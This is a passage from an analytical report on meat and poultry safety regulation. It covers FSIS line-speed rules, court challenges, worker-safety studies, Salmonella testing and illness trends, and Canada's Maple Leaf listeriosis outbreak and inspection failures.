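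FSIS stopped taking waiver applications in March 2020, saying it had enough data to decide on a new rule. By 2024, plants with waivers produced a third of the country's young chickens. The evidence for turkeys is much more limited because only one turkey plant has a waiver to run at 60 birds a minute.

### Lawsuits over food safety

When the appeals court in Washington allowed sorting in 2002, it warned that it might view a permanent system differently from an experiment. Food & Water Watch and two individuals sued over the poultry rule in 2014, but the courts dismissed the case without deciding whether NPIS was lawful. They found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning that they had not shown the kind of personal harm required to bring a suit.

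In *Food & Water Watch v. Vilsack* (2015), the plaintiffs argued that the rule put people who eat chicken at greater risk of illness. The appeals court requires anyone who sues over a future risk to show that the government's action substantially increases the risk and that harm is then substantially probable. It held that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged this for the new system as a whole. They had figures on defects that employees missed in the pilot, but the system also gave inspectors more time for checks away from the line. Paying more for other chicken did not count as an injury either, because people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative risk. The inspectors' union sued separately and also lost on standing that year.

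In these rulings, the pilot's poor data counted against the plaintiffs, who could not use it to show that the new system was more dangerous than the old one. GAO had found that FSIS could not use the same data to show that the new system was as safe.

Consumer groups got further with their challenge to the swine rule. The court in *Center for Food Safety v. Perdue* (2022) considered their argument that sorters might trim away signs of disease, but it ruled for USDA.

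### The union case that restored the speed limit for pigs

The United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), which represents plant employees, challenged the swine rule in court in Minnesota. The union objected to having fewer inspectors and to removing the limit of 1,106 pigs an hour, arguing that faster lines would injure workers. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026) describes the court's decision.

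On 31 March 2021, the court held that FSIS had acted arbitrarily. FSIS had asked the public about worker safety and then declined to consider the answers, saying it had no authority over the subject. According to the court, the agency had long held that it could consider effects on workers even though it could not regulate them, and it had not explained why it changed its position. The rule was also inconsistent with FSIS's claim that it had no authority over worker safety, because it required each NSIS plant to attest every year that it had a programme for monitoring working conditions.

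The court struck down only the provision on line speed, and the limit returned on 30 June 2021. The rest of the rule survived, including the sorters and the smaller number of line inspectors. The court did not decide whether faster lines make pork less safe, and the agency could in principle have removed the limit again if it had answered the comments properly.

UFCW had also sued over the chicken waivers in 2020. FSIS agreed to reconsider them and began requiring plants to submit monthly data on worker safety. The case ended in April 2023 after 49 of the 50 plants with waivers received modified waivers. In March 2024, the National Chicken Council's *Washington Report* reported that USDA had won dismissal of another suit over the waivers.

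In November 2021, FSIS and the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) announced a trial of faster pig slaughter lines. Six plants, which slaughtered about 19 percent of the country's market hogs in 2024, received permission to run their lines at maximum speeds of between 1,206 and 1,450 hogs an hour.

### What the worker studies found

FSIS paid outside researchers to study workers at the faster chicken and pig plants and published their two reports in January 2025. The researchers looked mainly at musculoskeletal disorders, such as damage to muscles, tendons and nerves from repeated movements.

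In the poultry study, researchers visited plants, surveyed and interviewed workers, and measured the physical demands of their jobs. They judged 81 percent of the workers to be at increased risk, a figure DTN's *USDA Allows Faster Processing Speeds* (2025) also reported. Forty percent reported work-related pain, but pain was no more common at plants with faster lines.

The swine study enrolled 574 workers at the six trial plants and collected data from July 2024 to January 2025, after an earlier round of data had been too weak to show the effect of line speed. The researchers judged 46 percent of the workers to be at increased risk. Faster lines raised the risk at one plant and reduced it or had no effect at the other five. The study also measured air quality, because plants spray chemicals to kill bacteria.

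Risk was more closely linked to the piece rate, the number of parts one worker handles per minute. Suppose four workers share a task on a chicken line running at 140 birds a minute, and each handles 35. If the line speeds up to 175, each must handle almost 44, but adding a fifth worker brings the rate back to 35. In the poultry study, piece rates were similar at fast and slow plants, partly because faster plants put more workers on each job.

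FSIS concluded from this that "line speeds do not meaningfully impact worker safety". Industry reads the studies the same way. National Chicken Council's *NCC submits comments supporting USDA proposal to increase chicken line speeds* (2026) adds that the industry recorded 2.4 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2024, compared with 3.3 in food manufacturing overall. That rate is encouraging, but it relies on companies' own records and includes only cases serious enough for them to record. It is compatible with 40 percent of workers saying their jobs cause them pain.

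Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* reports that unions and workers warned against the faster lines. The studies give them some support, because neither shows that a plant can speed up safely without adding staff or spreading out the work. FSIS says it cannot require plants to do either. A plant that raised its speed and kept the same crew would raise the piece rate, which the researchers linked to injury risk.

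The plants in the trial were also likely to do well. Each had to have gone three years without an OSHA citation, and their managers knew that researchers were watching. Even if the six had been a random sample, finding a higher risk at one of them would be consistent with faster lines increasing the risk at anywhere from under 1 percent to about 64 percent of plants.

### The February 2026 proposals

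FSIS published proposals for poultry and pigs on 19 February 2026 and took comments until 20 April.

| Subject | Existing rules | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens under NPIS | 140 a minute, or up to 175 with a waiver | 175 a minute |
| Turkeys under NPIS | 55 a minute; one plant may run at 60 | 60 a minute |
| Pigs under NSIS | 1,106 an hour, or up to 1,450 with a waiver | No fixed limit |
| Record needed to go faster | Clean recent record; for chickens, also *Salmonella* at or below the limit | None in advance |
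| Worker safety | Plant attests every year that it has a monitoring programme | No attestation |

Losing the attestations would probably change little by itself. Plants attest only that they have a programme, and under the swine rule FSIS passed the attestations to OSHA without evaluating them. The monthly worker-safety data from chicken plants were more informative, but FSIS stopped requiring them in March 2025.

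Dropping the waiver conditions matters more for food safety. FSIS says the conditions have served their purpose, because plants have shown that they can keep control at higher speeds. But those plants had to qualify for their waivers and could lose them, and FSIS would now apply their results to plants that might not have qualified. Pig plants would still have to test, but they would no longer have to join the programme through which the trial plants shared their test results with FSIS.

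FSIS relies on the inspector in charge of each plant instead of these conditions. Inspectors can already slow a line, and the proposals state that they may do so at any point in the slaughter process if the plant loses process control or they cannot inspect each carcass properly. FSIS's reasons for slowing a line include repeated enforcement actions and, for poultry, recurring *Salmonella* positives. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) describes this as affirming the inspector's authority.

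This power could work faster than revoking a waiver, but it depends on inspectors' judgement and their supervisors' support. When GAO audited FSIS in 2002, the agency still had no agreed definition of repeated violations. Under the waivers, a plant knew in advance which results could make it lose the higher speed. A clear numerical trigger would keep some of that pressure without making every plant apply for permission.

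### FSIS's new evidence on pork

FSIS compared violations at the six hog plants with those at large plants under traditional inspection. It reported the share of checks that found a violation, which is fairer than the raw totals that made the earlier hog pilot look bad.

| Requirement, March 2022 to February 2025 | Traditional plants | Trial plants |
|---|---|---|
| General sanitation | 5.86% | 0.73% |
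| Sanitation procedures | 0.38% | 0.29% |
| HACCP verification | 1.79% | 0.12% |
| HACCP record-keeping | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| HACCP monitoring and corrective action | 0.05% | 0.15% |

The trial plants did better on sanitation and HACCP verification, and slightly worse on the last two measures. An eightfold difference in general sanitation is too large for line speed to be a likely cause. Well-run plants may have been more likely to join the trial, or inspectors may carry out and record their checks differently under the two systems.

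Comparing the same plants at different speeds would be more convincing. FSIS also published figures for May 2020 to June 2021, when these plants had no speed limit, but its comparison leaves out the months after the court restored the limit and before each plant got its waiver. In those months, the same plants, with the same sorters, had to keep to 1,106 pigs an hour. The period was short, but it could give a better idea of whether speed itself made a difference.

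The trial plants found *Salmonella* in an average of 1.63 percent of their own samples after chilling, almost the same as the 1.66 percent in the government's survey more than a decade earlier. This suggests that faster lines did not cause a large increase in contamination. The comparison can't rule out a smaller increase, because contamination across the industry may have changed since the survey.

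### Arguments for and against lifting the limits

The industry's case is mostly economic. The National Pork Producers Council said in *NPPC commends Sec. Rollins announcement to make permanent pork plant line speeds* (2025) that some farmers could have lost nearly $10 more per pig if the faster lines had ended. The Meat Institute argued in *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* that permanent rules would let companies invest and bring down prices. The National Provisioner reported that chicken companies without waivers compete with faster plants at home and abroad, and that machines do almost all the work on the part of the line that would speed up.

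FSIS's middle estimate of the net benefit is $184 million a year for poultry and $253 million for pigs. Its summary for pigs lists savings for industry and much smaller savings for the agency, but no benefit from fewer illnesses. So for pork, FSIS is mainly claiming that companies can save money without making food less safe.

The National Chicken Council also points out that *Salmonella* illnesses per million pounds of chicken eaten have fallen 9.2 percent since 2017. Many things besides line speed affect that rate, and if Americans ate about 10 percent more chicken over the same period, the total number of illnesses did not fall.

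The comparison with foreign plants shows that equipment can run at 200 birds a minute, but other countries may inspect differently. Canada, for example, already required sorters to be accredited in 2001, which the United States still does not. Higher speeds strengthen the case for requiring accreditation, because the carcass inspector has less time to catch what a sorter misses.

FSIS also now says it has no duty to consider worker safety, citing *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The Supreme Court held in that case that an agency reviewing a project's environmental effects need not analyse other projects that it does not regulate. FSIS says this overrules the Minnesota decision. A court might disagree, since the Minnesota case did not involve environmental review and concerned an agency that invited comments and then ignored them. But FSIS has also discussed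 the worker studies in its proposals, so its legal position is stronger than in 2019 even if its reading of the Supreme Court is wrong.

If FSIS does not protect plant workers from faster lines, the job falls to OSHA. In 2015 OSHA turned down a petition for a limit on work speeds in meat and poultry plants, citing its limited resources and saying that injuries depend on more than speed.

National Chicken Council's *OIRA releases 2026 regulatory plan and unified agenda* (2026) reported on 9 July that FSIS was still working toward a final poultry rule. The existing poultry and pig waivers last until FSIS finishes its rulemaking. If it abandons the swine proposal, the six trial plants will have to return to 1,106 pigs an hour.

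## Pathogens and illness after the 1996 rule

Food does not seem to have become less safe after HACCP. *Salmonella* became much less common on most raw meat and poultry, and infections with some other dangerous bacteria fell. But *Salmonella* makes about as many Americans ill as it did twenty years ago. It is also hard to attribute the cleaner meat to company-written plans, because government limits, chemical rinses and customers' demands changed at the same time.

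### *Salmonella* on raw meat and poultry

FSIS ran national surveys to set a baseline for each product, then tested plants as HACCP took effect there. The table gives the percentage of samples with *Salmonella*, using figures from FSIS's *Progress Report on Salmonella and Campylobacter Testing* (2021).

| Product | Baseline | 1998–2003 | 2005 | 2006 | 2010 | End of series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
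| Young chickens | 20.0 | 11.2 | 16.3 | 11.4 | 6.7 | 3.8 (2014) |
| Ground beef | 7.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 (2014) |
| Ground chicken | 44.6 | 22.5 | 32.4 | 45.0 | 18.8 | 28.0 (2012) |
| Ground turkey | 49.9 | 26.4 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 10.2 | 11.0 (2012) |
| Market hogs | 8.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 (2011) |
| Cows and bulls | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 (2011) |
| Steers and heifers | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 (2011) |

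Every product's Salmonella rate ended below its baseline, though some rates rose along the way. By 2005 the rate for young chickens had climbed most of the way back to 20 percent, and FSIS called the trend "of concern", according to CIDRAP News' *USDA aims to reduce Salmonella in meat and poultry*. Ground chicken was back at its baseline in 2006, although FSIS took only 222 samples that year. All these plants had been working under HACCP since at least 2000, so having a plan did not prevent these increases.

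Several changes in the testing make the series hard to read:

- Until 2006 FSIS reported only first-round tests at randomly chosen plants. It then began testing the worst plants most often and included follow-up tests. FSIS warns against comparing results from before and after the change.
- It stopped scheduling tests of cows and bulls in 2011, and of hogs, steers and heifers in 2012, because so few samples were positive (FSIS (2020)).
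- In July 2016 it changed the solution it uses to rinse bacteria off poultry samples.
- It now samples poultry plants up to five times a month and judges most of them on the past 52 weeks, where it once took a block of samples about once a year.

In 2006, FSIS began concentrating its sampling on plants that performed poorly, which should have raised the measured contamination rate for chicken. The rate fell anyway, so the improvement after 2005 is probably real. The new sampling may explain the small rise in ground beef between 2005 and 2006.

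Even the early tests did not measure how much of the chicken shoppers bought was contaminated. *Salmonella Enteritidis in Broiler Chickens, United States, 2000–2005* explains that each chicken plant supplied one rinsed carcass a day for 51 days. Any plant that slaughtered more than 20,000 birds a year was eligible, so a plant that slaughtered 25,000 in a year counted as much as one that slaughtered 43,000 in a shift. FSIS cautioned that the programme tracked plants and might not reflect national contamination, according to CIDRAP News' *USDA finding Salmonella less often in meat*.

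### The claim of a 66 percent fall

In 2003 USDA announced that *Salmonella* in raw meat and poultry had fallen by 66 percent in five years. The share of samples testing positive fell from 10.65 percent in 1998 to 3.6 percent in the first ten months of 2003, according to The Poultry Site's *Tests show salmonella in meat and poultry products drop 66%* (2003). Murano, the USDA under secretary, said the data "validate our scientific approach".

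The figures combine all seven products, and the mix of plants changed over time. FSIS tested only large plants in 1998, then added small ones in 1999 and very small ones in 2000. Most samples from large plants were chicken, and most from the smaller plants were ground beef, which is much less likely to carry *Salmonella*. Across 1998–2003, about 9.0 percent of samples from large plants were positive, compared with 4.9 percent from small plants and 2.5 percent from very small ones.

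Even if no plant had become cleaner, adding the smaller plants would have lowered the combined rate from about 9 to about 5 percent, which could account for roughly half of the fall USDA announced. FSIS also later decided that it had no reliable annual data for 1998 to 2003. Comparing each product with its own baseline provides better evidence, and it supports Murano's more modest claim that contamination had fallen in every category.

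FSIS's *Proposed Regulatory Framework to Reduce Salmonella Illnesses Attributable to Poultry* reports that the share of chicken samples with *Salmonella* fell by more than half between 2017 and 2021. According to the National Chicken Council (2026), FSIS has since found that the decline has levelled off.

### *E. coli* O157:H7 and *Listeria*

FSIS treated *E. coli* O157:H7 and *Listeria monocytogenes* more strictly than *Salmonella*. In 1994, before the HACCP rule, it banned raw ground beef containing *E. coli* O157:H7 by declaring it adulterated. Ready-to-eat meat containing *Listeria* was also illegal.

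In 2003 USDA announced declines in both, similar to the one it claimed for *Salmonella*. The share of ground beef samples that tested positive for *E. coli* O157:H7 had fallen by more than half in a year, but FSIS had just started testing plants it had previously exempted.

Reported infections with *E. coli* O157 also fell 44 percent between 1996–98 and 2010, and *Listeria* infections fell 38 percent, according to surveillance by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Salmonella* infections did not change significantly.

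This pattern suggests that banning a bacterium works better than asking companies to keep it within limits. But *Campylobacter* infections had also fallen, by 27 percent, although FSIS set no limit for that bacterium until 2011. The effect of the ban on *E. coli* O157:H7 is hard to separate from the effects of HACCP, the 2002 order that made beef plants reassess their plans, and the tests that large buyers demanded. The ban and the order came from the government. ConAgra's 2002 outbreak happened at a plant whose own plan had treated the bacterium as unlikely.

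### Illness from 2006 to 2023

CDC estimates that *Salmonella* from all sources causes over 1.3 million illnesses and 420 deaths a year in the United States. In its *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2024), FSIS acknowledged that its limits had reduced contamination of poultry but had "yet to have an observable impact" on illness. Reported cases per 100,000 people rose from 15.0 in 2006–08 to 15.3 in 2016–18 and 17.1 in 2019. The national target for 2030 is 11.5.

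CDC tracks illness trends through FoodNet, a network of ten state health departments that covers about 16 percent of the population. CDC's *FoodNet 2023 Preliminary Data* reports that *Salmonella* and *Listeria* infections were unchanged in 2023 compared with 2016–18. Infections with *Campylobacter* and with the group of toxin-producing *E. coli* that includes O157:H7 increased.

Some of these increases may come from better diagnosis. Clinics now use rapid tests that find infections without growing the bacteria, and doctors order them more readily. CDC says most of the extra cases are true infections that laboratories would once have missed. It also says some increases seem to outpace the spread of the new tests.

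Haemolytic uraemic syndrome is a kidney failure that usually follows infection with toxin-producing *E. coli*. Patients are ill enough that doctors are likely to find it with or without a new test. The syndrome's rate in 2022 was the same as in 2016–18, so a large real increase in dangerous *E. coli* infections is less likely.

### Why cleaner chicken may not reduce illness

Chicken causes only about 10 percent of reported *Salmonella* cases, by FSIS's figures. Of the roughly 7,600 cases a year in FoodNet's area, FSIS assumes that 66 percent come from food and that 89 percent of those originate in the United States. It attributes 17.3 percent of those domestic foodborne cases to chicken, or about 770 a year. If cleaner chicken prevented half of these, total reported cases would fall by only 5 percent. A few large outbreaks from other foods, or wider use of rapid tests, could easily hide a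 drop that small.

So the flat total is weak evidence that cleaner chicken did nothing. Chicken's share of outbreaks is a better test. If illnesses from chicken had halved while other sources stayed the same, that share should have fallen by almost half. Williams and Ebel, cited by FSIS, found that the share was essentially unchanged between 1998 and 2017. Americans ate 15 percent more chicken per person by the end of that period, but the increase would offset only a small part of a 50 percent drop in risk.

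A study by Powell, also cited by FSIS, points the other way. Powell sorted reported *Salmonella* illnesses from 1996 to 2019 by serotype, a strain-like grouping that laboratories use. Illnesses from serotypes associated with poultry declined, while those from other serotypes rose. This pattern is consistent with poultry becoming safer and other sources getting worse. The main difficulty is that other foods can carry the same serotypes, so safer eggs, for example, might explain some of the decline.

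If illness from poultry did not fall much, the way FSIS measures contamination may help explain why. In applying its limits, FSIS counts a sample as positive whether it contains a few cells or thousands. Suppose 20 birds in 100 carry *Salmonella*, 18 with one unit of bacteria each and two with 100 units each. A plant that cleans ten of the lightly contaminated birds halves its positive rate but removes less than 5 percent of the bacteria.

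The limits also count all serotypes equally, though some are much more likely to make people ill, so a plant could improve its score by getting rid of the less dangerous types. In 2014, 3.8 percent of young chickens carried *Salmonella*. Enteritidis, one of the serotypes that worry FSIS most, was on 0.50 percent, compared with 0.52 percent in 2013.

Most of the long series covers whole carcasses, but many people buy parts or ground meat. Cutting and grinding can spread bacteria from one bird to many portions. FSIS had no *Salmonella* limit for chicken parts until 2016. Today a plant can meet the limit for ground chicken with 25 percent of its samples positive, compared with 9.8 percent for carcasses.

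Chemical rinses may also have made chicken look cleaner in tests than it was. A chemical left on the carcass can keep killing bacteria in the sample bag, and the sampling solution FSIS adopted in 2016 is meant to neutralize it. Some of the decline before then may therefore be a testing error. That error cannot explain the 2017–21 decline, which came entirely after the switch. The new solution also caused laboratories to recover significantly less *Campylobacter* from chicken parts and turkey carcasses, and FSIS changed its laboratory method in 2018 to fix this (FSIS's *Constituent Update Special Alert* (2018)).

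Few hog carcasses tested positive for *Salmonella* before FSIS stopped testing them, yet pork's estimated share of *Salmonella* illness rose from 9.3 to 11.7 percent in a decade, according to the Safe Food Coalition (2026), a group of consumer organizations and a union of plant workers. A larger share does not necessarily mean that pork caused more illness, since illness from other sources may have fallen. FSIS has no current national test results to check this against.

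### What made contamination fall?

Only large plants needed HACCP plans in 1998, so the rule's staggered start could have been a good natural experiment. But FSIS phased in its *Salmonella* testing on the same schedule, so it had no comparable results from smaller plants that didn't need plans yet. The lack of reliable annual data for those years makes the rule's effect even harder to estimate now.

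Differences between plants of different sizes offer some indirect evidence. The table shows the percentage of young chickens with *Salmonella*.

| Plant size | 2006 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 10.4 | 1.1 |
| Small | 12.7 | 4.5 |
| Very small | 19.8 | 17.0 |

All three groups had to write and follow HACCP plans, but only the first two clearly improved, so having plans alone can't explain the difference. Large plants can more easily afford new equipment and rinses, and may have had customers who insisted on low *Salmonella* counts. Large plants may also have written better plans.

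FSIS changed its own methods in 2006 too. It grouped plants into three categories by their test results, tested the worst plants more often and announced a new policy on reporting results. It now posts each plant's category online. Chicken contamination fell every year from 2006 to 2014, which fits the idea that testing plants and publishing their results puts pressure on managers. But FSIS also set a stricter limit for chicken in July 2011, and no group of chicken plants went without these changes to serve as a comparison.

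FSIS also made a weaker argument, citing a "dramatic reduction" in *Salmonella* at persistently poor plants after it sent specialists to assess them. Plants picked for bad results tend to do better next time even without a visit, because some of those results were bad luck.

FSIS cites two studies by Ebel, Williams and colleagues as evidence that the limits it introduced in 2016 for ground poultry and chicken parts reduce contamination. Even if the limits do, that supports government measurement, since FSIS sets them and does the testing. Comparisons of plants inside and outside the new inspection systems, such as HIMP, have mostly found little difference in *Salmonella*. The two groups differed in who sorted carcasses, but both had HACCP plans, so these comparisons don't measure the effect of HACCP itself.

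Evidence from HACCP in other industries has similar limits. *The Importance of Hazard Analysis by Critical Control Point* examined *Salmonella* control in Swedish animal feed, where HACCP-based monitoring was voluntary from 1984 and compulsory from 1991. One of its analyses found that the number of infected chicken flocks changed little for about four years after 1984 and then fell considerably. But in 1984 Sweden also began requiring flocks to be tested before slaughter and stopped compensating farmers for infected flocks it destroyed, which gave farmers a strong reason to keep *Salmonella* out, whatever the feed mills did.

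### The withdrawn *Salmonella* framework

FSIS has had trouble enforcing its *Salmonella* limits since the Supreme Beef ruling. A plant that exceeds a limit gets more tests and a review of its HACCP plan and sanitation. FSIS may act if the plant has not regained control after 90 days, but it does not suspend inspection solely for exceeding a limit.

In August 2024 FSIS proposed a limit that it could enforce. Raw chicken carcasses, chicken parts, ground chicken and ground turkey would have counted as adulterated if a sample contained at least 10 *Salmonella* cells per gram or millilitre and any detectable amount of a listed dangerous serotype. For chicken, the listed serotypes were Enteritidis, Typhimurium and a close relative of Typhimurium. Plants would have had to hold each sampled lot until the result came back. The proposal addressed the two main weaknesses of the old limits by accounting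 for both the quantity and the type of bacteria.

The proposal would also have changed what FSIS knew about companies' own controls. It would have required slaughter plants to use statistical methods to judge whether their processes were in control, look for the cause when results went wrong, and send their microbial test results to FSIS electronically. In return, FSIS planned to phase out the old limits and stop publishing plants' categories.

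An earlier draft went further and would have required plants to treat *Salmonella* as a likely hazard in arriving birds and to have flocks tested before slaughter. Consumer groups supported this. Industry groups answered that FSIS had no authority over farms, and that under HACCP plants should decide how to run their own food safety systems. Small producers feared the cost. FSIS dropped the requirement, saying research did not yet support a limit for arriving flocks.

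FSIS did not expect the proposal to prevent much illness. It estimated that the rule would cost industry $16.4 million a year and bring $20.5 million in benefits, of which only $4.35 million came from preventing illness caused by chicken. It also cited an estimate that illness caused by chicken costs the country $2.8 billion a year. The $4.35 million and $2.8 billion figures may be based on different ways of valuing illness, but the gap is so large that the rule would probably have prevented only a small fraction of cases. Few lots would presumably have met both conditions, and FSIS would have tested only some of them.

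On 25 April 2025, FSIS withdrew its proposal to reduce *Salmonella* in poultry. It had received 7,089 comments, most of them from letter-writing campaigns, and said the issues they raised needed more thought, including the agency's legal authority, the choice of serotypes and the effect on small producers (Federal Register (2025)). A month earlier, USDA had scrapped its food safety advisory committees, according to CIDRAP News' *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*. One of the committees had advised FSIS on how to improve its *Salmonella* limits.

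FSIS kept a narrower ban but delayed enforcing it. In May 2024 it declared breaded, stuffed raw chicken adulterated if it contained at least one *Salmonella* cell per gram, because people often mistake these products for cooked ones. In December 2025 it postponed the testing that would enforce the ban, saying that available methods gave false positives at low levels (FSIS's *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products*). Consumer Reports (2026) urged FSIS to reverse the delay.

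### The 2026 pilot

FSIS announced a voluntary pilot for poultry plants on 26 June 2026 and published further guidance on 10 July. A plant can join by measuring *Salmonella* at several points in its process to find where the amount rises or falls ("biomapping"), or by adding at least one validated critical control point for *Salmonella* to its HACCP plan.

Biomapping should be more informative than a test at the end of the line. If bacteria increase between plucking and gutting, for example, managers know where to look. Plants have to count the bacteria at each point as well as detect them. They may ask FSIS to let them take fewer of the routine samples required before and after chilling.

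FSIS will judge participating plants over a period of 13 to 52 weeks, according to the National Chicken Council's *FSIS launches salmonella biomapping pilot for poultry processing establishments* (2026). A shorter period can reveal a recent problem sooner, but it relies on fewer samples. At five samples a month, 13 weeks gives about 15. A plant with *Salmonella* on 20 percent of its birds, about twice the current limit, would pass about 17 percent of the time on 15 samples, but only about 4 percent on 51. FSIS would need more samples per month to detect problems sooner without passing more plants that exceed the limit.

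Industry and consumer groups largely agree that FSIS should consider how much *Salmonella* is present. The chicken council asked for this in its March comments, and ProFood World reports that FSIS plans to shift its testing toward quantity and the most dangerous serotypes. The groups disagree about what should happen after a bad result. In *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is*, the lawyer Bill Marler argues that FSIS already knows enough to declare *Salmonella* an adulterant and that better measurement is no substitute for doing so. The pilot may well help willing plants improve, but it does not replace the enforceable limit that FSIS withdrew.

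### Cuts to illness surveillance

On 1 July 2025 CDC cut the number of pathogens that FoodNet sites must track from eight to two, *Salmonella* and toxin-producing *E. coli*, making reporting of *Campylobacter*, *Listeria* and four others optional. CIDRAP News' *CDC cuts back foodborne illness surveillance program* reports that CDC's talking points suggested reduced funding was the reason. The health department said other systems still tracked the remaining pathogens. Minnesota and Maryland planned to keep tracking all eight, but Colorado said it might have to cut back.

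Craig Hedberg, a food safety specialist at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that other CDC programmes do more to detect outbreaks. FoodNet is most useful for measuring trends, because its staff check with laboratories that every diagnosed case gets reported. Frank Yiannas, a former FDA official, told the Associated Press that for certain pathogens "we won't know as accurately as possible if we're getting better or worse" (*CDC dramatically scales back program that tracks food poisoning infections*).

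The following summer, cyclospora, a parasite also on FoodNet's optional list, caused more than 11,000 reported illnesses in 41 states (CBS News' *How Trump admin cuts have compromised food safety* (2026)). In *Cyclospora Boosts Fears That Worse Foodborne Outbreaks Are Ahead* (Wells and Armour, 2026), experts said that cuts to public health had hampered the response. The outbreak provides little evidence about meat inspection. It does show that large outbreaks still get noticed, though a gradual rise in scattered cases is easier to miss.

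For meat and poultry, the loss of *Campylobacter* data matters most. CDC also changed how it counts *Campylobacter* infections from 2024 onward, which makes comparisons with earlier years unreliable (Straight Arrow News' *Cyclospora, salmonella outbreaks beg the question* (2026)). If FSIS now lets all chicken plants in the new inspection system run at 175 birds a minute, CDC will have neither consistent earlier data nor complete new data to show whether more people fall ill from *Campylobacter*, one of the main bacteria in chicken.

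## Canada's company-led verification and two outbreak inquiries

Canadian meat companies also write and run their own HACCP plans, and the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) checks them. In 2008, deli meat from a Maple Leaf Foods plant killed 22 people. The company had been finding *Listeria* on its production lines for months, but the rules did not require the company to report this or inspectors to ask about it. In 2012, beef from XL Foods made 18 people ill even though CFIA staff worked in the plant. Official inquiries found fault with both the companies and the agency. In October 2026, CFIA stopped daily inspections at plants that do not ship to the United States.

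### How CFIA checks company plans

Canada created CFIA in 1997 by merging the food inspection work of three federal departments, and made HACCP compulsory in federally registered meat plants in 2005. The Listeriosis Investigative Review, which Sheila Weatherill led after the government appointed her to investigate the 2008 outbreak, describes the system. Companies swab their own equipment and test for bacteria. Each plant's quality assurance team has at least three people, so that one does a task, another monitors it and a third verifies it. CFIA must endorse every HACCP plan, whereas FSIS declined to approve plans in advance.

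In April 2008, CFIA introduced the Compliance Verification System (CVS) in nearly 400 plants. It combined the requirements of several older inspection programmes into one list of tasks, with a written procedure for each. On each visit, an inspector did the tasks due that day, checking whether the company's plan was sound, up to date and properly followed. Some tasks were due daily and others monthly or yearly. At plants making ready-to-eat meat, inspectors verified the sanitation programme once a month.

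Inspectors also had to audit each plant's main control systems once every two years. Under the previous system they were supposed to audit every three months, but Maple Leaf's Bartor Road plant in Toronto had only three of the approximately twelve audits due between 2005 and 2007. CFIA reviewed fish plants every six months, because research had found that standards tended to slip when full inspections were eight months or more apart.

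CFIA had piloted CVS in about 120 plants, including Bartor Road. It extended the system nationwide after little evaluation of the pilot and without working out how many inspectors it would need. It developed training for the inspectors but did not fully deliver it.

Canada took more care when it let poultry companies sort their own carcasses. It required sorters to train and pass tests and, as GAO noted in 2001, brought plants into its Modernized Poultry Inspection Program in phases. Plants also had to use statistical process control, which means tracking results over time to check whether a process stays within its limits. Maple Leaf did not track its *Listeria* test results this way.

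### Positive tests at Maple Leaf

According to the official summary of Weatherill's findings (Independent Listeriosis Investigative Review, 2009), 57 people fell ill. Almost 80 percent of them lived in a long-term care home or had been in a hospital that served the contaminated meat. Maple Leaf had recently begun selling large packages of low-salt deli meat to such institutions, and sales had grown from 20 cases a week to between 2,000 and 3,000. Salt slows the growth of *Listeria*, so the company was selling a riskier product to people more likely to die from an infection. It did not change its safety procedures to account for this.

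The plant regularly swabbed its equipment and surroundings for *Listeria*. The table sets the results beside the course of the outbreak.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer and autumn 2007 | Positive tests on lines 7 and 8 every two to three weeks |
| First week of February 2008 | More positive tests on line 7 |
| March and April | More positive tests on line 8 |
| Week of 19 May | More positive tests on both lines |
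| 3 June | First known person falls ill |
| 17 June | First death |
| Week of 23 June | More positive tests in the plant |
| 18 July | Investigators first identify Maple Leaf as a possible source |
| 7 August | CFIA opens a food safety investigation |
| 17 August | First recall |
| 20 August | Plant closes |
| 24 August | Recall of everything the plant made |

After each positive test, employees cleaned the line and tested again. The new tests came back negative, so managers treated each case as a separate problem they had solved. The company's own policy required it to look for trends in the results, but nobody did, and nobody checked whether the bacteria were *Listeria monocytogenes*, the dangerous species.

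A few negative tests after cleaning are weak evidence that the bacteria are gone. Suppose a contaminated machine sheds enough bacteria for one swab in five to detect them. Three follow-up swabs would all be negative about half the time even if the cleaning had no effect. Repeated positives on the same line over several months are much stronger evidence that the contamination is persistent.

Experts whom Maple Leaf hired after the outbreak concluded that the most likely source was meat residue deep inside the slicing machines, where ordinary cleaning did not reach. Weatherill heard that taking apart, sanitizing and reassembling the slicers would have meant closing the plant for three days, though others said it could take much less time.

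Doctors and public health officials could not have made up for the missed warnings. Symptoms of listeriosis can take up to 70 days to appear, and linking cases to a particular food takes weeks more. Weatherill concluded that delays in the official response made little difference, because people had eaten most of the contaminated meat before anyone knew there was an outbreak. The best chance to prevent the deaths was inside the plant, in the months before June.

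### What the inspectors looked at

Bartor Road's HACCP plan required the *Listeria* tests, but the company did not have to report the results to CFIA, and no CVS task required inspectors to ask for them. At ConAgra in 2002, inspectors had thought that the company's private tests were outside their authority, but at Bartor Road inspectors did not review even tests that were part of the HACCP plan.

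Inspectors also had little time. The day-shift inspector at Bartor Road covered seven plants, including cold stores. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about 69 minutes for each, including travel and paperwork. The plant did its main cleaning between midnight and the morning shift, when CFIA did not schedule visits, so inspectors did not see whether workers took the slicers apart.

Some inspectors liked CVS because they only had to follow its instructions. Weatherill heard that inspectors did not always show curiosity, and that CFIA did not expressly encourage them to use their judgement or follow up on something odd. A checklist makes inspections more consistent, but an inspector who completes every task on it can still miss a hazard it doesn't cover.

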